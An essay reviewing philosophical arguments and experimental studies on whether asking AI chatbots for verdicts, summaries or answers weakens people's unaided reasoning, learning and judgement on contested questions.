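In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) argue that someone who asks an AI for a moral judgement is treating it as human, even if they would deny it. In their example, Jason asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to wear a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party. People normally ask questions only of those who can answer them, so Jason presupposes that the chatbot can judge his conduct. In their view, judging conduct means applying a system of values, which they think only humans do.

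They argue for this but did not measure what any user believed. The last step of the argument is doubtful, since Jason might see the chatbot as a quick way to find out what most people would say. But he does seem to assume that something else can settle the question for him after hearing only his side. He would have assumed much less if he had asked why his sister-in-law might have been upset.

The chatbots did little to challenge the presupposition. Ayad and Mitra generated 690 requests for judgement, modelled on 23 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. They chose posts on which no verdict had won more than 60% of readers' votes. None of the four models refused to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while the other three more often discussed the situation without giving one. The requests were simulated and newer models may behave differently, but this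 is one of the few tests that use questions people disagree about.

### What citizens owe one another

Eleanor's diet is mostly her own business, but if she votes to ban factory farming, she helps impose her view on a farmer who may lose his living. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens should be ready to explain their votes on the most basic political questions with reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept. "A chatbot told me it was wrong" is not such a reason, because the farmer can't dispute it and, if he trusts a different chatbot, has no cause to accept it. Howell similarly says in passing that someone who can't explain a moral belief is less fit to take part in a system that governs others.

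One objection is that few voters meet this standard now. Many follow a party or a newspaper, and representative government exists partly so that people don't have to study every bill. Rawls also limited his requirement mainly to constitutional matters and basic justice.

Eleanor could also ask the chatbot for arguments and repeat them to the farmer. That would be enough if she only had to state reasons, but not if she had to defend them, because the farmer might ask why the ban covers his hens and not her leather shoes. If she works out an answer herself, she has begun to understand her own position, but if she has to look at her phone, she is still only repeating the chatbot's arguments.

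### Reasoning with other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people are bad at thinking alone, though Kant's picture of people using their own minds may suggest that they should. In a 2011 paper and their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they propose that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could justify themselves to others, persuade them, and judge the reasons others offer. We would then expect people to be lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, but more demanding when they assess someone else's.

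An experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others supports this. They asked participants to solve reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from someone else. Among those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument. Discussion can also help a great deal. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a well-known logic puzzle, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups. But both experiments used problems with right answers, where one person who sees the solution can show it to the rest. On contested questions, discussion often makes the views of like-minded groups more extreme.

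The theory can support using AI. Eleanor could tell a chatbot why she thinks meat is fine and ask for the best objections. She could do this at any time, without the risk of offending a friend, and she would probably judge the objections more critically than she judges her own arguments. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish telling someone that it's raining from pointing out of the window. An objection can work like pointing, because Eleanor can judge its strength for herself even if she doesn't trust the chatbot.

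It can equally be used against AI verdicts. If Eleanor asks only for the answer, she neither produces nor assesses arguments. If she asks for help defending her existing view, the chatbot may just supply more one-sided arguments than she could have thought of herself. Mill also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who actually believed them, and a chatbot that will argue either side on request is at best a substitute for such people.

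Some evidence suggests that people don't assess a chatbot's reasons very closely. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked 663 people about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when someone online would pay $300. An AI then recommended the selfish option, followed by sensible reasons, a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons involving sentient laptops. Sensible reasons moved people no more than the bare recommendation did. Absurd reasons moved them the other way, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

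*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a moral dilemma. So people seem to notice terrible arguments, as Mercier and Sperber would expect, but to gain little from decent ones. Participants may already have thought of the sensible reasons, though, since the uses of an extra $100 are obvious. The researchers also measured how far people's answers moved, not whether people could explain their answers afterwards, which is what Hills cares about.

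### A loss without a decline in skill

People who think reliance on AI erodes reasoning, including those who share Vallor's worry about moral skill, expect abilities to fall. Suppose a good removal test found that, after a year of asking for verdicts, the AI group could weigh evidence and build arguments on new questions as well as the control group. The erosion view would be wrong about those people. Hills could still say that they had lost something, because they had spent the year forming beliefs they couldn't account for.

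Researchers could test part of this claim by asking the AI group to explain each verdict they had accepted, apply it to a new case and answer an objection to it. The control group would do the same for conclusions they had reached themselves. If Hills is right, the AI group should do worse on these tasks even though they do equally well on new questions.

A skilled person might invent a good explanation on the spot, so the researchers could also tell participants that a newer version of the chatbot gives the opposite verdict, without saying why. If Eleanor's belief is based on the chatbot's verdict, she will probably go back to eating meat. Someone who gave up meat because of how chickens live would want to know what had changed about their lives. Even perfect scores on every test of reasoning wouldn't settle whether Eleanor is worse off for basing her belief on the chatbot's verdict, because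 that is a question about values.

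## Whether people reason worse once the AI is taken away

Researchers have run a fair number of studies that test people after taking the AI away, mostly with students and almost all using questions with known answers. The results conflict. In some studies, people who had used AI did worse afterwards than people who never had it. In others the two groups did about the same, and in one careful trial the AI group did somewhat better. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in how people used the AI.

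### Three short experiments on fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. The AI group had GPT-5 in a chat window beside the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. The window then disappeared without warning, and both groups worked on the same last three problems without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

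The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension. The percentages below are for the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
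| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone very weak at fractions could solve three with AI but not without it. As a result, the control group lost 43 of its 163 members, while the AI group lost only 6 of 191. Many of those 43 were probably weak at fractions. In the most extreme case, where none of the people dropped from either group would have solved any of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

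In the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared, and dropped people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also got a window, which showed worked solutions to the easy problems and disappeared at the same time as the AI group's window. With these changes, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (0.20 standard deviations). The AI group still skipped problems slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24).

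Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in each fraction experiment (9 of the 17 points in the first and 3 of the 6 in the second). The rest comes from extra wrong answers.

Some details of the second experiment still favoured the control group. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice, so it partly tested whether people remembered working through it. The control group's instructions also urged them to use pen and paper and take their time, while the AI group's instructions encouraged them to use the AI. People who already had their working in front of them had an advantage when the windows disappeared.

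The reading experiment comes closest to contested questions. Each problem gave two short texts that disagreed, and people did five problems with access to GPT-5 and then three without it. In one of the last three, an analyst calculates that a new bus lane would slow most commuters down in its first year, and two economists argue that the gains from bus lanes take several years to appear. The right answer is that the economists would ask the analyst to check whether the delays last. To get it, the reader has to work out what evidence would bear on the disagreement, which is part of weighing opposed evidence, but doesn't have to decide whether the city should build the bus lane.

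The AI group solved 13 percentage points fewer of these problems. With only about 84 people per group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.73 standard deviations. The control group's instructions also told them, again, to take their time.

### People who took answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it.

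| Group | People | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly took direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Mainly asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Said they did not use the AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The researchers randomised only who had the AI, and people chose how to use it, so the results don't establish that direct answers are harmful and hints are harmless. The 37 people who said they left the AI alone solved 12 percentage points more of the test problems than the control group, although both groups had worked unaided. They were probably better at fractions or keener from the start. If the keenest people in the AI group avoided the AI, those who took answers were probably less keen than average, and might have done worse than the control group even without the AI.

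Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between these groups on the three easy opening problems. That is some reassurance, but a person can do well on one-step problems and still give up on longer ones. Liu and colleagues also say that the comparison does not necessarily show cause and effect.

Researchers can establish causation only by randomly assigning people to get answers or hints. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards more active use of the same AI tool. In four, those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, steering made no clear difference. The pattern in the table is therefore probably at least partly causal, though we can infer little from its size.

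### Mathematics lessons in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is the best known of the six studies. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

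The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. The third had a tutoring version, whose hidden instructions included the correct solution, pupils' common mistakes, and a rule to give hints but never the full answer. The following averages come from scores in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

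| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutoring version | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored about 50% higher in practice than those with textbooks, but 5.4 points lower in the exam. That gap is usually quoted as 17% of the textbook group's score, and equals 0.19 standard deviations. Pupils with the tutoring version scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, but did no better or worse in the exam.

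The plain chatbot does not seem to have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods, although GPT-4 got these problems right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which it often made mistakes with problems on which it rarely did. Its errors of logic lowered pupils' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, where pupils who had absorbed a wrong method would have repeated it. It seems more likely that pupils copied the answer, right or wrong, and learned little from it, since their most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?"

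The result may still hold for current models, even though they rarely get school mathematics wrong. If the harm came from copying, a chatbot that is always right would do as much harm, and perhaps more, because pupils would have less reason to look at the working.

Practice and exam marks both counted towards pupils' final grades, so they had a reason to try, unlike the people solving fractions for a flat fee. The tutoring version differed from the plain chatbot in both withholding answers and having the correct solution, and the experiment didn't test these differences separately. Withholding answers probably explains most of the difference in exam marks, because the chatbot's errors had little effect on them.

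The pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. This supports the claim that people fail to notice when AI reduces their practice. But the exam came straight after the practice, on topics the pupils were still learning. The loss was a smaller gain from the lesson, and the study could not show whether AI erodes skills that pupils already have.

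### Undergraduates tested a week later

Contractor and Reyes got a different result with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. The researchers allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI, gave them ChatGPT accounts, and forbade AI for the rest. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without help. They had not been told there would be more tests.

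On the first test, the control group got 56.3% of questions right, and the students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, the control group got 50.0% and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 standard deviations). The later result is less certain, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group's second essays also got higher marks, by 0.24 standard deviations, with similar uncertainty.

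Part of the first gain may come from cheating. Students allowed AI were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit breaking the rules of the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers found no rule-breaking in the second session, so the later scores are better evidence.

One likely reason AI helped these students but set back the Turkish pupils is that the two groups needed different things. A teacher had just gone over the topic with the pupils, so they needed practice. The students knew almost nothing about their topic and needed explanations, which a chatbot gives well. Of the students allowed to use AI, 56% asked it to explain concepts and 29% asked it to draft text, according to the chat logs.

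The time limit also mattered. Everyone had 35 minutes and nearly everyone used most of it, so students who saved effort on writing spent more time reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes point out that outside the laboratory many people use AI to finish sooner. A student who finishes an essay with AI in ten minutes and then stops may learn less than one who spends 35 minutes without it, even if AI makes each minute more productive.

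The essays are more relevant to contested questions than the fraction problems. For one, students had to decide which of three barriers to carbon capture was the most critical and defend the choice with evidence. Graders who did not know which students had used AI marked each essay, as did an AI model. The later essays by students who had used AI gained most on the use of evidence and examples (0.35 standard deviations). However, this was one of five scores, and the second essay was on the same topic as the first. Students who know more about carbon capture have more evidence to cite, so the result doesn't show that they would argue better about a new topic.

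Contractor and Reyes also compared students by how they used AI. A research assistant read the logs and judged that 61% of the users worked with the AI, 9% let it do the work, and the rest mostly did both. On the test a week later, those who let it do the work scored 0.24 standard deviations below the control group, while those who worked with it scored 0.24 above. This fits the difference between giving answers and giving hints, but only about six or seven students let the AI do the work.

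The comparison also depends heavily on who sorts the conversations. In the July version of Contractor and Reyes's paper, an AI model sorted them, and 32% of users fell in the group that let AI do the work. That group scored 0.19 standard deviations above the control group a week later.

### Using AI and giving up reasoning

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether people learn less because they ask an AI for help or because they don't think enough before asking. They analysed how 124 American graduates solved logic puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, went through a 20-minute middle phase, then worked alone again.

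In the middle phase, one group had no help. The other two had a button that revealed the correct place of one object. Each click deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other, and a solved puzzle earned one point. The button was a simulation and always correct. It resembles a bare AI verdict more closely than a chatbot does in one way, because it gave a conclusion without a reason.

In the last phase, the three groups placed objects with similar accuracy. The group that previously had the cheap help button was slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 in the group without help. With only about 40 people per group, the study would miss a true difference in accuracy of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time, so the similar scores don't show that the help was harmless.

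Wu and colleagues then calculated the share of time each person spent on a puzzle before first asking for help. People with a higher share improved more, while the number of times they clicked the button was unrelated to improvement after accounting for initial ability. For an otherwise average person, working alone for one more of the 20 minutes was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers.

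This result is what one would expect if AI help does harm by displacing people's own reasoning, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimated link was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246, which only just excludes zero. Wu and colleagues call the link an association because they randomised the price of help but let people decide how long to think. Someone who is making progress on a puzzle has more reason to keep working alone, and may also have been more likely to improve anyway. The measure is also coarser than it sounds, because anyone who never clicked the button counts as having worked alone 100% of the time. That was 75 of the 124 people, including everyone in the group that had no button.

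### What the trials find on average

An average over many trials is weak evidence of what people can do without AI unless every trial took the AI away before the final test. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a meta-analysis that set out to measure "student learning" but reported a large benefit in "academic performance", 0.7 standard deviations across 69 studies. Academic performance can include work that students did with the AI's help, as the practice scores in Turkey did.

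Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised trials, excluding their own, in which students took a test without AI after practising either with it or, in the control group, without it. Those who had practised with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers ten studies of programming courses, finds a benefit of 0.14, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so the effect could easily be zero. The paper suggests that results may depend on whether students kept the AI during the test.

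So the average removal test on students does not show harm. The individual trials vary a great deal, though, as these summaries by Contractor and Reyes show:

| Trial | Students | What the AI group had | Effect without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics in Turkey | 839 | Plain GPT-4 chatbot | −0.19 |
| Bassner and colleagues, programming in Munich | 275 | ChatGPT | −0.01 |
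| Franco and colleagues, Esperanto in Nottingham | 572 | ChatGPT | +0.04 |
| De Simone and colleagues, English in Nigeria | 759 | Chatbot sessions guided by teachers | +0.21 to +0.24 |
| LearnLM Team, mathematics in Sierra Leone | 1,423 | Gemini's guided-learning feature in half of lessons | +0.26 |

The two trials in this table with clear gains gave pupils a structured form of AI over several weeks. In the Munich trial, students with ChatGPT did better on the programming exercise but learned no more than the control group, a mild version of what happened in Turkey. The pooled gain therefore describes AI as schools and researchers have deployed it, often with a teacher present. It is much weaker evidence about a person at home who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true and moves on. The pool also excludes working professionals and people recruited online, so Liu and colleagues' experiments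 would not have qualified.

All 14 trials measured how well students learned a subject, such as physics or dentistry. None tested the broadest version of the erosion view, which predicts that using AI on one topic makes people worse at reasoning about another.

### Rival explanations of a drop

After losing AI, people may do worse than a control group even if their reasoning is as good as before. The control group has just spent a quarter of an hour practising the skill, so it should be ahead.

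The AI group may also have stopped trying. After pasting in a dozen answers for a flat fee, participants may reasonably have concluded that nobody cared whether they could add fractions. Or the last problems may have felt harder because the earlier ones were so easy. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar, that people who are used to AI finishing tasks in seconds come to expect that speed. If so, an answer book would have had the same effect, and a run of very easy problems might have too.

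Fatigue doesn't explain these results well. The control group had done more work by the time of the test and should have been more tired, so fatigue would have narrowed the gap. Boredom is harder to rule out, since copying answers is dull.

Researchers could separate the remaining explanations by changing the experiment, because each predicts something different.

| Change to the experiment | If the cause is lost practice | If people stopped trying | If the contrast with easier work is to blame |
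|---|---|---|---|
| Test again a week later | A gap remains | The gap probably shrinks | The gap disappears |
| Pay for each correct answer in the test | The gap remains | The gap shrinks | The gap may shrink |
| Test an unrelated skill, such as word puzzles | No gap | A gap | A gap |
| Add a group that practises alone, then does very easy problems just before the test | This group does as well as the control group | It does as well as the control group | It does worse than the control group |

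Liu and colleagues paid people a flat fee and tested them immediately on the same skill, so effort, contrast and lost practice could all have contributed to the results. The extra skipping suggests effort or contrast, though people also skip problems they can't do. The Turkish pupils' grades depended on the exam, so they are less likely to have simply stopped trying. Lost practice best explains their results and fits the evidence that they copied.

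If an hour with a chatbot makes people impatient, the impatience might carry over to any slow task, including reading two conflicting studies on a contested question such as a phone ban. If it only deprives them of practice at fractions, their ability to judge the studies should be unaffected. Liu and colleagues found a gap in both fractions and reading, but participants in each experiment used AI for the same kind of task they were later tested on, so neither experiment shows a spillover from one kind of task to another.

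### From minutes to years

Most of these effects followed less than an hour of AI use. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days, or whether they build up. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this.

Suppose each session with AI lowers a person's unaided score by *d* points, and the person recovers a share *r* of any existing deficit before the next session. If the deficit just after one session is *D*, the deficit just after the next is (1 − *r*)*D* + *d*. The deficit stops growing when these are equal, at *D* = *d*/*r*. As an illustration, take *d* = 6, the gap in the second fraction experiment, and some invented values of *r*.

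| Share recovered between sessions | Eventual deficit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 points |
| 50% | 12 points |
| 10% | 60 points |

In the first case, a person who uses AI every day for ten years never drops more than 6 points and recovers by the next morning. In the last case, someone who would have scored 77% ends up at 17%. The experiment's results fit both cases equally well, because it measured *d* but gave no information about *r*. The calculation also assumes that people keep using AI in the same way, but they might notice their reasoning getting worse and change their habits.

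Another reason short experiments can't stand in for long ones is that a skill people already have doesn't fade in 15 minutes, though the AI group can miss a little practice. If adults lose the habit of checking sources, they will probably lose it over months of hardly ever checking them.

Studies without randomisation have followed students for longer. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, tracked 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. After pupils took up AI, they scored 18% higher on homework and finished it 30% faster, but within six months their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Their scores fell by 18% in high school entrance exams and by 24% in college entrance exams, and the full loss appeared only after about two years. The losses were largest in social science subjects, where pupils are more likely to meet contested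 questions, although closed-book exams may mostly test memory.

In percentage terms, these losses are slightly larger than the 17% in the Turkish trial, but they appeared in pupils' regular exams and not just in a test straight after using AI. They may be the result of small losses adding up, and a short experiment would miss an effect that takes two years to appear. But pupils chose when to start using AI and, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*, reported their own use. The researchers compared changes in scores among pupils who started at different times, which removes the effect of fixed differences between them, such as ability, but not of anything else that changes when a pupil starts using AI. For example, a pupil who loses interest in school at fourteen may start using AI for homework because of it, and her grades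 would have dropped anyway.

Contractor and Reyes report that in the Chinese study the exam losses were concentrated among pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as everyone else scored the same as non-users. Either lost practice or lost interest could explain this pattern.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a commercial mathematics platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It finds less study time and less learning, but it did not use random assignment.

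A randomised study lasting a year or more would be the best evidence, but it would be hard to maintain a control group, since few people would give up AI for a year at a researcher's request. Suppose relying on AI verdicts worsens reasoning by 0.20 standard deviations. If everyone followed their assignment, about 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. But if only 70% of the AI group relied on verdicts, and 30% of the control group did too, the average difference between the groups would shrink to 0.08 standard deviations. The study would then need about 2,450 people per group, plus more to allow for dropouts.

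Researchers could avoid some of these problems by letting everyone keep a chatbot and randomising what it does. One version would open with a verdict, and the other would set out the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user. More people would probably stick with the version they were given. The study would isolate the effect of giving verdicts rather than information, which no trial described here has done, but it could not measure the effect of having AI rather than no AI.

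The tests would also have to differ from most earlier ones. Participants would need to take one at the start and another every few months, on disputes that hadn't come up in the study. They should take each test several days after last using the chatbot and be paid for good work, so that a temporary drop in effort isn't mistaken for a loss of ability. Graders could score how many considerations people found and how well they dealt with evidence against their view, but not which side they took.

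*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes that evaluations like this should allow for four results: a benefit, a penalty, practical equivalence, or no clear answer. The last two are easy to confuse because both can come with an estimate close to zero. Suppose researchers agree in advance that a difference under 0.10 standard deviations is too small to matter. If the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.06, they can say that relying on AI made no practical difference. If it runs from −0.30 to 0.25, they can't tell whether relying on AI helped, hurt, or made no practical difference.

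Researchers would also need to study teenagers separately, because finding that adults keep their skills would not show that teenagers acquire them.

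## What AI help does to judgement and argument on disputed questions

Most of the trials that gave people AI help and then took it away tested them on fractions, school mathematics or programming. Fewer studies have given people AI help while they weighed conflicting documents, researched a political issue or judged whether a news story was real. These tasks are closer to the contested questions people bring to chatbots. But the researchers measured different things, and only one of these studies tested people's unaided judgement over several weeks.

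### A decision with documents on both sides

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people in the US to imagine sitting on a city council. In the scenario, a company that has contaminated the local water offers to deal with the problem if the city drops its lawsuits and gives up future claims. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and write an essay explaining why. They had seven documents, including a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet against the offer, a trade union's resolution in favour of it, and a largely irrelevant interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

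The researchers randomly gave people either 10 or 30 minutes. They also randomised whether people had a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had all seven documents loaded. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes, so only the 10-minute limit put people under time pressure.

The scoring ignored which way people decided, so it suits a contested question. An essay gained a point for each of these:

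- a valid argument, taken from a list of all those the documents support
- a reference to a document
- a comment on how far a document can be trusted

An essay lost a point for each made-up claim, writing error or repeated argument. Suppose Dana makes one valid argument about the cost of the clean-up, cites the leaked estimate, points out that the company may have reasons to set it too low, and then repeats her first argument. She gets 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 points. An AI model marked the essays, and one of the researchers marked 100 of them as a check. The model and the researcher agreed about 95% of the time on whether an essay contained a given argument.

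Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer, so four against and one for gives a score of 3. After the essay, people summarised the documents from memory, and their summaries were scored out of seven.

| When people had the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
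|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes, but people who started alone wrote the best ones when given 30. If the chatbot's effect didn't depend on the time available, chance would produce a pattern this strong less than once in a thousand experiments.

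The individual gaps are much less certain than the overall pattern. With 10 minutes, people who started with the chatbot did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly. Judging by the reported standard errors, people who never had the chatbot scored about 0.42 standard deviations higher than those who had it early, and about 0.36 higher than those who had it throughout. When the groups are combined, people who started alone scored about 1.2 points higher than those who started with the chatbot, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 2.0. This is fair evidence that starting with AI made the 30-minute essays worse, though there are other ways to combine the groups.

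The effect on memory was larger. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout scored about 0.6 standard deviations lower on recall than those without it. They also judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44%, although Zhi and colleagues advise caution about that result. Both groups understood the basic facts in the documents about equally well.

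### Why the advantage reversed

Hardly anyone can read seven documents and write a good essay in 10 minutes. Summaries help, and summarising was the most common use among people who had the chatbot early. People who got it for the last three minutes or so had little time to use it, and 38% of them barely used it.

People who started alone seem to have used the 30 minutes to read all the documents, return to them while writing, and think of points the chatbot hadn't supplied. Counting only arguments that hadn't come up in any chatbot reply they saw, their 30-minute essays contained about two more than the 10-minute essays. Among people who started with the chatbot, the extra 20 minutes added 0.3 of such an argument or less. They also went back to the sources less. People who had the chatbot throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without it.

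Over 30 minutes, the chatbot gave people with continuous access an average of 6.7 valid arguments, but their essays contained only 4.4. A better model might not have helped much, because people were already leaving many of the chatbot's arguments unused.

The early and late groups both had 10 minutes with the chatbot and 20 without it, but in opposite orders. The late group scored 1.26 points higher, which suggests the order matters, although this gap was not significant either. Zhi and colleagues think the chatbot's first replies anchor people to the documents and ideas it mentions. Most people who started with the chatbot said they had used it to summarise or clarify the documents, not to make the decision for them. If the anchoring explanation is right, AI can narrow people's thinking without giving them a verdict. A simpler explanation is that people with a good summary felt most of the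 work was done, and their pay didn't depend on how well they wrote.

A person can get a low one-sidedness score by considering the other side or by making few arguments at all. If every argument counts for one side or the other, we can work out the average number on each side from the total and the difference. People without AI made 5.12 arguments on average, with a difference of 4.41 between the sides, so they made about (5.12 + 4.41) / 2 = 4.8 arguments for the side with more and 0.4 for the other.

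| When people had the chatbot (30 minutes) | Arguments on the side they argued more | Arguments on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Throughout | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Last third | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Never | 4.8 | 0.4 |

People who thought alone for half an hour came up with less than half an argument for the other side on average, much as Mercier and Sperber would expect. People who started with the chatbot did hardly any better, and looked less one-sided mainly because they made fewer arguments for their own side. People who got the chatbot late did add opposing arguments. Eight of these 48 people had argued only against the offer, and after using the chatbot they each added an average of about two arguments for it. One participant asked the chatbot for a verdict ("Should the city accept or reject Hallman's $19 million offer?"), but the reply included a list of pros and cons,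 and the participant added some of the pros to the essay.

The experiment never tested participants on a second dispute without AI, so the scores measure how well they argued about one polluted town, not whether their reasoning had changed. Participants also had to stay for the full 10 or 30 minutes, whereas someone at home who had a summary after three minutes might stop there. The scoring rewarded making many points and citing many documents. A council member who thinks the health risk is decisive might write a short essay about that alone, and would score badly.

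The groups rated their own critical thinking similarly afterwards. This supports the claim that people don't notice when AI changes how they reason, and is another reason to be wary of surveys that ask them about it.

### Written answers after chatbots and after search

*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that compared a chatbot with a search engine on a question scientists had not settled. In spring 2023, the researchers asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictional friend, Paul, on whether sunscreen with mineral nanoparticles might harm his health. The students had 20 minutes to research the question with either ChatGPT or Google. They then wrote a recommendation without notes, which the researchers scored on which relevant points it mentioned.

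The Google users averaged 1.87 out of 7 for how well they justified their advice, and the ChatGPT users averaged 1.20, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Both scores are low. The ChatGPT users also found the task less demanding. Their recommendations were no more alike than those of the Google users, which goes against the worry that chatbot users will all end up repeating the same answer.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It used GPT-3.5, which relied on a fixed body of training data, and chatbots were so new that the researchers began each chat with an explanation of how to use the chatbot. PsyPost's *Study finds ChatGPT eases students’ cognitive load* also points out that 20 minutes is short and suggests that the gap might be larger on longer tasks.

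Later results are more mixed. Zhi and colleagues found a gap about half as large with GPT-4o and a full set of documents, although they compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the documents. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 found moderate benefits of language models for higher-order reasoning, with important caveats. If those averages include work that students did while using AI, they have the same weakness as the earlier figures on academic performance. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates using ChatGPT reported being more mentally engaged but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods.

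Chatbots and search engines often give people different facts, which could explain why people write different answers after using them. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested whether the form of the answer also matters. Their paper, whose abstract appears in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. In the second, 1,979 people received the same information as either a series of linked websites or a ChatGPT-style summary. Another experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, so that people's feelings about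 the two companies couldn't explain any difference.

People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning than people who used web search, and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and less original. In a further experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from rated the AI-based advice as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). These differences remained even when the summaries came with web links.

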